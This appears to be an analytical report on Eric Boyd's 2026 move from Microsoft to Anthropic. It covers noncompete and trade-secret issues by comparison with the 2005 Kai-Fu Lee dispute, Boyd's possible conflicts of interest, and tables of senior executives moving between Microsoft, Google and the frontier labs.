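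### The fight over Kai-Fu Lee

Kai-Fu Lee was a Microsoft vice president and an expert in speech recognition. In July 2005, while he was on sabbatical, Google hired him to set up and run a research centre in China. Microsoft sued Lee and Google on 19 July, claiming that Lee had broken his one-year noncompete and that both had stolen trade secrets.

Within about ten days, Steven Gonzalez, a judge in Seattle, issued a temporary order barring Lee from doing anything for Google that could compete with Microsoft (Nagel, 2005, *Microsoft Wins First Scrimmage Against Google in Employee Lawsuit*). After a two-day hearing in September, Gonzalez replaced that order with a narrower one that would last until the trial. Lee could recruit staff in China and help choose a site. He couldn't work on search, speech or natural language processing, or set the centre's budget, according to Deeth Williams Wall's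 *Noncompetition Agreement Valid*.

Both companies claimed victory. Google's lawyer said the ruling basically let Lee do what Google wanted from him. Microsoft was pleased that the court had found that Lee "misled Microsoft" and misused confidential information while he still worked there, according to InternetNews' *Ruling Lets ex-Microsoft Exec Work at Google*. The next day, Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith, offered to settle if Google accepted the same limits until 18 July 2006, techpartner.news' *Ex-Microsoft exec able to work for Google* reported.

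Google had also asked a federal court in California to void the noncompete. The judge put that case on hold until the Washington case ended, so California's rule didn't help Lee in time.

The companies settled in December, less than three weeks before the trial date, and Lee kept his job at Google, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Kai-Fu Lee and Google Settle with Microsoft* (2005). eWeek's *Google, Microsoft Settle Dispute Over Employee* reported that the terms were confidential and that all the parties agreed to say nothing more to the press. Microsoft had kept Lee from doing part of his work for about five months.

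On the noncompete alone, Microsoft might have had a stronger case against Boyd than against Lee. Gonzalez let Lee recruit because that didn't break Lee's agreement with Microsoft, but barred him from working in his old fields. Boyd ran large models for customers at Microsoft and moved to Anthropic to do the same, so a judge who applied the same limits could have kept him from most of his new job.

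In other ways Microsoft's case against Boyd would have been weaker than its case against Lee. Nobody has publicly accused Boyd of misleading Microsoft or misusing its information, and the finding that Lee had done so must have hurt him in court. Microsoft had also said in 2022 that it didn't endorse noncompetes as a way to keep staff, and a lawyer for Boyd would have quoted that.

The larger difference was commercial. In 2005 Google was a rising competitor, and Microsoft had little to lose by suing it. Anthropic was a customer with a $30 billion commitment, and Microsoft relied on its models to improve Copilot. At most, Microsoft could have delayed Boyd's move by about a year. That doesn't seem worth a public fight with a partner, and Microsoft's lawyers may well have reached the same conclusion.

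### What he can't take with him

Boyd still has duties to Microsoft that don't depend on a noncompete. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't have it, as long as its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. In a 1999 case about insurance agents who had memorized client lists, Washington State's supreme court decided that this protection includes information a person remembers.

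A company can go to court before anyone has misused a secret, but it needs evidence of a threat. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge can't stop someone from taking a job, and can't restrict their work merely because they know a lot.

Microsoft's confidentiality agreements probably protect more information than trade secret laws do, since such agreements usually cover anything the company treats as confidential. Pannoni and Coleman reminded staff in 2022 that their confidentiality duties would remain.

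Boyd may also have promised not to recruit his former colleagues. Such nonsolicitation agreements will stay enforceable under Washington's new law if they meet its requirements, according to Cates (2026), in *Washington State Bans Non-Compete Agreements*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington Bans Nearly All Noncompete Agreements* (2026) advises employers to strengthen them before the ban starts. Such a promise could be inconvenient for Boyd, who has engineers to hire and left about 1,500 people behind at Microsoft. But these agreements usually prohibit only approaching people, so Anthropic could probably still hire a Microsoft engineer who applied without Boyd's encouragement.

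Anthropic has its own rule for employees who leave. They will lose a special class of voting stock if they go to work for a competitor, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The penalty is mild because those shares carry limited votes and have no financial value.

#### Prices, capacity and OpenAI's systems

Boyd's job at Microsoft gave him access to information that Anthropic would find useful. How much he learned in each area isn't public, so the entries below are inferences from what his group did.

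| What he may know | Whose secret it is | How Anthropic could use it |
|---|---|---|
| What Azure charges other big customers, and its costs | Microsoft's | To bargain for lower prices |
| Where and when Microsoft will have free GPUs | Microsoft's | To predict late deliveries |
| How OpenAI's models run on Azure | OpenAI's and Microsoft's | To make Claude cheaper to serve |
| Which Foundry customers prefer GPT to Claude, and why | Microsoft's and the customers' | To win them over |

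The information about OpenAI is probably the most sensitive. Engineers who serve a model need to know its size and how many requests each copy can handle. A competitor could use this to estimate what OpenAI spends on each answer, and therefore how far OpenAI could cut its prices. Microsoft's staff may also have needed to prepare for new OpenAI models before their release.

OpenAI could sue over its own secrets, and it has much less reason than Microsoft to be lenient with Anthropic. But there's no sign that Boyd has shared any confidential information.

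Most of what makes Boyd useful is general skill, which isn't secret and belongs to him. He can draw on 17 years of experience to tell an Anthropic engineer how to keep a service running when a whole cluster fails, but he shouldn't say how many GPUs OpenAI uses for each copy of a model. Many questions fall between these two. For example, he may know from Microsoft's failures that some design doesn't work, and it would be hard for him to forget this when his own teams propose it.

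This problem shrinks with time. Microsoft's plans for new GPUs change every few months, and OpenAI has released newer models since Boyd left. A price he remembers from March 2026 may already be of little use in a December negotiation. His knowledge of how Microsoft thinks about its largest customers will probably stay useful for longer.

He may also have known less about Azure's capacity than his title suggests. Guthrie's cloud infrastructure organization probably handled much of the planning behind the $30 billion contract. Boyd would have known more about Foundry, including how well Claude was selling against OpenAI's models.

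### On both sides of one contract

Boyd had a possible conflict of interest before he left Microsoft. For at least a few days, and more likely weeks, he ran the group that offered Claude to Azure's customers while discussing a job with Claude's maker, Anthropic. Suppose that in March he had to decide whether Foundry should promote Claude or an OpenAI model to a large bank. Promoting Claude might have been the right choice for Microsoft, but it would also have pleased his future employer.

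Companies usually deal with this by asking the person to disclose the talks and hand such decisions to someone else, but few people tell their employer about another job until they have a firm offer. It isn't known whether Boyd told Microsoft early, and there is no evidence that he favoured Anthropic.

Anthropic has to check that each block of Azure capacity arrives on time and works properly, because it can cancel what Microsoft fails to deliver. Now that Boyd works there, his teams are the obvious people to do this. He knows Microsoft's engineers and may still own Microsoft shares, which could make him lenient, but knowing the engineers could also help him get a faulty cluster fixed quickly.

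Microsoft delivering computing capacity to Anthropic late is a realistic worry. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. That capacity may not be meant for Anthropic, but if it is, Boyd might have to advise Anthropic on whether to cancel part of its contract with Microsoft, his former employer.

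Neither company seems to have mentioned any limits on Boyd's work, and Anthropic didn't immediately respond when Redmond Magazine asked for comment on the hire. This is only weak evidence that no limits exist, because companies often agree on them in private letters, and even the terms that ended the public fight over Lee were secret. If Microsoft asked for something in return for letting Boyd start so soon, it may have asked him to stay out of negotiations over the Azure contract for a while and not to recruit from his old team.

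## Which way do senior people move between Microsoft and the frontier labs?

Senior people have moved in both directions since January 2024. Public reports name five who joined Microsoft from a frontier lab, or six counting a borderline case, and three, including Boyd, who left Microsoft for one. Most senior people who leave Microsoft do not join a frontier lab, and Google's businesses outside its frontier lab have hired more of them than the labs have.

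### Nine moves in three years

The count covers direct moves between January 2024 and early December 2026. Each person must have been a vice president or above, or the named head of a large team, in either the old job or the new one. Patil, Anthropic's chief technology officer, is not counted because Anthropic hired him from Stripe, the payments company, though he once held a senior engineering job at Microsoft.

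Sébastien Bubeck was the first of the three to leave Microsoft for a lab. *Microsoft artificial intelligence VP Bubeck to join OpenAI* (Bass, 2024) reported his move in October 2024. Irina Ghose, who spent 24 years at Microsoft, ran its business in India until December 2025. A month later, Anthropic hired her for the same job, before it had opened an office there, according to Reuters' *Anthropic appoints Microsoft veteran Irina Ghose as India MD* (2026). Boyd joined Anthropic in April 2026.

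The first arrivals were Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, co-founders of Inflection, a startup that trained its own AI models. In March 2024 Nadella announced that they would form a new organization, Microsoft AI. Three more people came in 2025 from the teams behind Gemini, Google DeepMind's main family of models, according to CRN's *20 Big Microsoft Executive Hires So Far In 2025* (2025). Farhadi is a borderline case because he came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that trains its own models but not the most capable ones.

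| Person | Old job | New job | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sébastien Bubeck | Vice president for AI, Microsoft | Joined OpenAI | October 2024 | Bass |
| Irina Ghose | Managing director, Microsoft India | Managing director for India, Anthropic | January 2026 | Reuters |
| Eric Boyd | President of AI Platform, Microsoft | Head of infrastructure, Anthropic | April 2026 | Bloomberg |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founder, Inflection | Chief executive, Microsoft AI | March 2024 | Nadella |
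| Karén Simonyan | Co-founder and chief scientist, Inflection | Chief scientist, Microsoft AI | March 2024 | Nadella |
| Adam Sadovsky | Senior director, Google DeepMind | Corporate vice president, Microsoft AI | 2025 | CRN |
| Amar Subramanya | Vice president of engineering, Google (Gemini) | Corporate vice president, Microsoft AI | July 2025 | CRN |
| Dave Citron | Senior director of product, Google DeepMind | Corporate vice president, Microsoft AI | August 2025 | CRN |
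| Ali Farhadi (borderline) | Head of Ai2 | Head of Microsoft's superintelligence team | By August 2026 | Foley |

The table is almost certainly incomplete, because reporters write about famous people and big titles, and a vice president's quiet job change may appear only on LinkedIn. Three missing names could reverse the balance. The table also doesn't show who stayed. For example, Apple announced in December 2025 that it had hired Subramanya, about five months after he joined Microsoft.

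### When Microsoft hires a whole team

The five clear arrivals came from two bursts of recruiting. In the first, Nadella announced that "several members" of Inflection's team had chosen to join Microsoft. However, Business Insider's *11 executives and researchers who left Google in 2025* (2025) reported that Microsoft had absorbed most of the team in a $650 million "acqui-hire", a deal in which a company pays mainly for the staff.

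An engineer at Inflection that month faced a very different choice from Boyd's. The founders and many colleagues were leaving, so staying may have seemed riskier. Counting each engineer's move as separate evidence of a preference for Microsoft would be misleading. Even Suleyman and Simonyan, who have separate rows in the table, moved as part of the same deal.

Suleyman then recruited from DeepMind, which he had co-founded in 2010 and which Google later bought. He had left Google in 2022. *Microsoft Poaches Google's DeepMind AI Researchers for Copilot* (Jackson, 2025) reported that his group had hired about two dozen people from DeepMind by July 2025, citing an anonymous source who had spoken to CNBC. GeekWire gave a similar number in August but described the hires as coming from Google, so some may have worked outside DeepMind.

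Few of the two dozen people Microsoft hired from Google DeepMind were executives. Despite its headline, *Microsoft Hires 24 AI Executives From Google's DeepMind Team* (Kanchwala, 2025) describes researchers, engineers and product specialists. Sadovsky and Subramanya clearly meet the seniority rule. Kanchwala also names Sonal Gupta and Tim Frank, whose ranks are less clear.

Microsoft was still hiring this way in 2026. GeekWire, which published Foley's interview with Farhadi, reported that more former Ai2 researchers had joined Microsoft's superintelligence team. In August, current and former DeepMind staff said in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) that Microsoft and Meta were aggressively poaching people with cash-heavy offers.

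Moves in each direction are even if Microsoft's recruiting from Inflection, DeepMind and Ai2 counts as one effort per organization. Microsoft then made three such efforts, and three people left it separately for labs.

### Google's other businesses

An Azure executive who leaves for Google Cloud is joining one of Microsoft's competitors in AI, but not a frontier lab as the term is used here. The best source for these moves is CRN's annual lists of departures, *15 Biggest Microsoft Executive Departures In AI, Data, Security* (2024) and *25 Big Microsoft Executive Departures So Far In 2025* (2025). The source for 2026 departures is Digitpatrox's *Inside Microsoft’s wave of executive departures*, a copy of an April article by Tom Warren of The Verge. Microsoft's *Updates in two of our core priorities* (2026) is the source for the one arrival in 2026.

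| Person | Old job | New job | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gail Giacobbe | Vice president of product, Microsoft Office | Vice president, Google | February 2024 | CRN |
| Hernan Asorey | Chief data officer for a Microsoft sales group | Vice president, Google | February 2024 | CRN |
| Andre Alfred | Vice president of Azure security, Microsoft | Senior director, Mandiant (Google) | February 2024 | CRN |
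| Saurabh Tiwary | Corporate vice president for Copilot, Microsoft | Head of cloud AI, Google | June 2024 | CRN |
| Nanette McFerran | Vice president in finance, Microsoft | Senior director, Google Cloud | March 2025 | CRN |
| Roger Yu | Vice president of engineering, Azure AI | Senior director of engineering, Google | April 2025 | CRN |
| Lindsay Myers | Vice president in sales, Microsoft | Vice president, Google Cloud | May 2025 | CRN |
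| Vishnu Nath | Vice president, Microsoft Office | Head of product for Google Chat | March 2026 | Digitpatrox |
| Umesh Shankar | Chief technologist for cloud security, Google | Corporate vice president, Microsoft AI | March 2025 | CRN |
| Hayete Gallot | President of customer experience, Google Cloud | Executive vice president of security, Microsoft | February 2026 | Microsoft |

Eight people left Microsoft for Google's other businesses and two came from them. These counts exaggerate Microsoft's loss, because the table uses lists of departures for 2024 and 2025 but a list of hires only for 2025. In 2025, the year with both, three people in the table left for Google and Shankar moved from Google to Microsoft. Including the three Gemini recruits, Microsoft hired four senior people from Google and lost three.

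The people weren't interchangeable, though. McFerran and Myers worked on deals and sales, while the Gemini recruits had built AI products.

Yu's move is the most relevant to Boyd's case. Yu was a vice president who led more than 100 engineers on the Azure AI Platform, including the Azure OpenAI service, so he almost certainly worked in Boyd's group. He joined a competitor a year before Boyd, the group's president, left.

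### Where did 54 departing executives go?

Going by their stated destinations, none of the 25 people on CRN's 2025 list went to a frontier lab. The table below sorts them, along with the 15 people on the 2024 list and the 14 whose departures Warren described in 2026. Warren's article is the nearest thing to a formal list for that year.

| Destination | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Who, in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
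| Frontier lab | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Google, outside DeepMind as far as known | 5 | 4 | 1 | Yu, Robinson, McFerran, Myers |
| Other technology companies | 7 | 11 | 1 | Aisien, Kyriacou, Deb, Garcia, Bryson, Weinert, Kalin, Barga, Graham, Smith, Elder |
| Outside technology | 1 | 3 | 0 | Wright, Henao, Rose |
| Own startup or projects | 0 | 1 | 1 | Dohmke |
| Retired | 1 | 2 | 3 | Peesker, Brill |
| No new job named | 1 | 4 | 7 | Yarkoni, York, Young, Heise |
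| Total | 15 | 25 | 14 | |

Two of the Google moves, David Robinson's in 2025 and Erik Zwiefel's in 2024, are missing from the earlier table because neither man's titles clearly meet its rule for inclusion. Yu's exact unit at Google isn't known. If it is DeepMind, the 2025 share would be 4% instead of zero.

The zero for 2025 is more informative because CRN gave extra weight to people who left for a major competitor, which should have made moves to labs more likely to appear on its list. But many of the 25 worked in sales, marketing or finance. Libby Saylor Wright, for example, had helped run a retail sales group and now leads a children's charity in Atlanta. Labs hire salespeople too, but the list is a poor sample of people who can run AI systems. Only Yu, who went to Google, had a job much like Boyd's.

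Zero out of 25 is also consistent with a modest share of senior leavers going to frontier labs. If the true share were 11%, a random group of 25 would include no such moves about one time in 20.

In 2026 Boyd makes the share 1 in 14, or 7%. Half of those 14 people had no publicly known next job in April, and some may have joined a lab since. Later departures don't seem to change the picture:

- Frank Shaw, the head of communications, according to *Microsoft head of communications Frank Shaw leaving after nearly 30 years* (Herrera, 2026)
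- Peter Lee, the former head of Microsoft Research, according to *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky* (Stiffler, 2026)
- Roslansky, who didn't name a new job, according to Millward
- Vasu Jakkal, a security executive who also didn't name a new job, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Vasu Jakkal Reveals Security Leadership Role Departure*

There is no sign that any of the four has joined a lab. Including them would make the 2026 share 1 in 18.

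Across the three years, 1 of 54 people went to a frontier lab. That share is probably too low, because both CRN lists stop before the end of the year. Bubeck left in October 2024 and Ghose in December 2025, so two of the three known moves to labs are missing from the lists. Adding only those two would give 3 of 56, which would be too high because it leaves out everyone who went elsewhere in those months.

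In the other direction, 3 of the 20 people on CRN's list of Microsoft's 2025 hires came from a frontier lab, all of them from Google rather than OpenAI or Anthropic. CRN favoured recruits from major competitors here too, so the true share is probably below 15%.

### Does Microsoft stand out among Anthropic's hires?

Of the five senior infrastructure people Anthropic is known to have hired in 2026, one came from Microsoft and two had become known for their work at Google.

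| Hire | Joined in 2026 | Came from | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Hughes | February | Stack Infrastructure, a datacentre company | More than eight years at Meta |
| Eric Boyd | April | Microsoft | Yahoo |
| Ross Nordeen | May | xAI, which he co-founded | Tesla |
| Amir Salek | August | Unclear | Ran Google's AI chip business until 2022 |
| John M. Wilson | October | Google | – |

Haranas gives the backgrounds of Hughes and Nordeen, and Deccan Chronicle gives that of Salek, who delivered the first seven generations of Google's chips. Salek had left Google's chip business four years earlier, so his move to Anthropic can't really count as a loss for Google. Even if he isn't counted, Microsoft only ties with Google, xAI and Stack at one person each. Microsoft seems to have no equivalent to the run of Google veterans that Udinmwen described.

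Microsoft doesn't stand out as a source of OpenAI's hires either. CRN's *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (2026) lists four source companies in its title, but not Microsoft. OpenAI also hired two leaders of Google's cloud partner programme, Colleen Kapase and then a colleague named Larson, according to CRN's *OpenAI Hires Google Cloud Partner Director To ‘Shape And Scale’ Global Ecosystem*. The president of Wiz, a security company that Google bought in 2026, became OpenAI's chief revenue officer, according to CRN's *OpenAI Hires Google’s Wiz President As New CRO To ‘Scale’ AI Models*.

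Google has lost famous scientists as well. In June, Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI and Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic, within a day of each other. Google may have more of the people that labs want, since it has trained frontier models and designed AI chips for years, while Microsoft spent much of that time serving OpenAI's models.

### What the workforce studies measure

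Larger studies of AI workers mostly cover researchers and engineers. The newest is by Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 people at 10 companies using public information compiled in August 2026. Zeki left out managers and executives, so Boyd wouldn't be in the study.

Nolan, citing Zeki, reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Zeki's ratio for DeepMind fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan gives no ratio for Microsoft.

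These ratios are biased toward companies that are growing fast. Suppose two labs each start the year with 1,000 researchers and lose 100. If one hires 2,000 people and the other hires 200, their ratios of hires to departures are 20 and 2, though they kept staff equally well.

But growth doesn't explain all of Anthropic's lead. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year, a net gain of 152 people for every 100 at the start of the year. With 22 arrivals per departure, the net gain is 21 people per departure, so about 7 of every 100 would have left. The same calculation for OpenAI, with 97% growth and 5.7 arrivals per departure, gives about 21 departures. This comparison is rough because the growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios are for 2025, but OpenAI's figure is about three times Anthropic's.

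Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before the study, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If those were the three most common destinations, less than 14% went to Microsoft. But Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, named Microsoft's superintelligence team as one of the groups reducing DeepMind's share of hiring in Europe.

The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm's report based on a database of more than 650 million professionals and 80 million organizations. According to the summary in Fortune (2025), Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For moves between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

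Anthropic's 80% retention rate may partly reflect its fast growth, since many employees at a quickly growing company arrived only a few months ago and have hardly had time to quit. The figures are also from May 2025, before most of the growth that led Anthropic to hire Boyd, and they don't separate executives from other employees.

SignalFire (2026) doesn't update those rates. It treats six labs as a single group and compares their staffing with that of 12 large technology companies, including Microsoft. It does give a useful baseline of about 9% of engineers leaving, presumably each year, compared with about 13% of people in sales and design.

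There seems to be no public count of the senior people who stayed at Microsoft, so the rate of departures to labs is unknown. If Microsoft had 500 people at vice president level or above, an invented number, and they left at the engineers' rate, 45 would leave each year, or 135 in three years. The three known moves to labs would be about 2% of those departures. A few unreported moves could double that share, but it would still be small.

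### A drain from Microsoft, or ordinary circulation?

In the article that Digitpatrox copied, Warren argued that there was a drain from Microsoft, writing that the company was "struggling to retain talent" while its stock price was low. At one point in March, the shares were down more than 30% over six months. Microsoft responded by loosening the link between stock awards and bonuses so that managers could reward strong performers more freely, which is some evidence that it was worried about losing them.

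But Microsoft was also encouraging some people to leave. The same article describes a one-time early retirement programme for long-serving American employees, and on 26 October Microsoft announced a "Voluntary Exit Offer". The total number of departures is therefore weak evidence of a talent drain. Warren saw no clear connection between the people who had left.

Over the three years in the table, more senior people joined Microsoft from the labs than left for them. If the labs were draining Microsoft's senior staff, departures should outnumber arrivals by a growing margin. The latest year fits that pattern better. One person left for a lab in 2024, none in 2025 and two in 2026, while arrivals went from two to three to none, or one if Farhadi is counted. This could easily be chance. If three departures fell at random across three years, at least two would land in 2026 about a quarter of the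 time.

Some people also return to Microsoft, as ordinary circulation would predict. Six of the 20 recruits on CRN's 2025 list had worked there before, including Citron and, if an internship counts, Subramanya. Gallot spent more than 15 years at Microsoft, left for Google and returned in February 2026. None of the three who went to labs has come back, but two of them left Microsoft within the past year.

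Some people in AI now change employers very quickly. In July 2025 Meta offered Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's AI models team, $200 million over several years, according to a Bloomberg report that CRN cited. By mid-2026, CRN listed Pang among OpenAI's recruits from Meta. Given such quick moves, Boyd's departure from Microsoft after 17 years doesn't need a special explanation.

The numbers fit movement in both directions better than a drain from Microsoft, but Microsoft and the labs have been looking for different skills. Microsoft hired people who could build models and consumer AI products, while Anthropic hired Ghose to run a country business and Boyd to run its infrastructure. Anthropic's hires fit SignalFire's finding that labs are starting to resemble large technology companies, with sales teams and big finance and recruiting departments. As the labs become more like Microsoft, more of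 Microsoft's managers will have the experience the labs need, so more of them could leave even if nothing gets worse at Microsoft.

The best evidence that Microsoft is losing senior people to competitors is that Yu and Boyd both left Azure's AI engineering for competitors within a year. But Microsoft also hired Schuchman from Atlassian, Rajneesh Singh from Amazon and Ashish Kelkar from Meta for the same division in 2025. A proper test would find out where everyone who held a senior engineering job in Azure AI in January 2024 works now.
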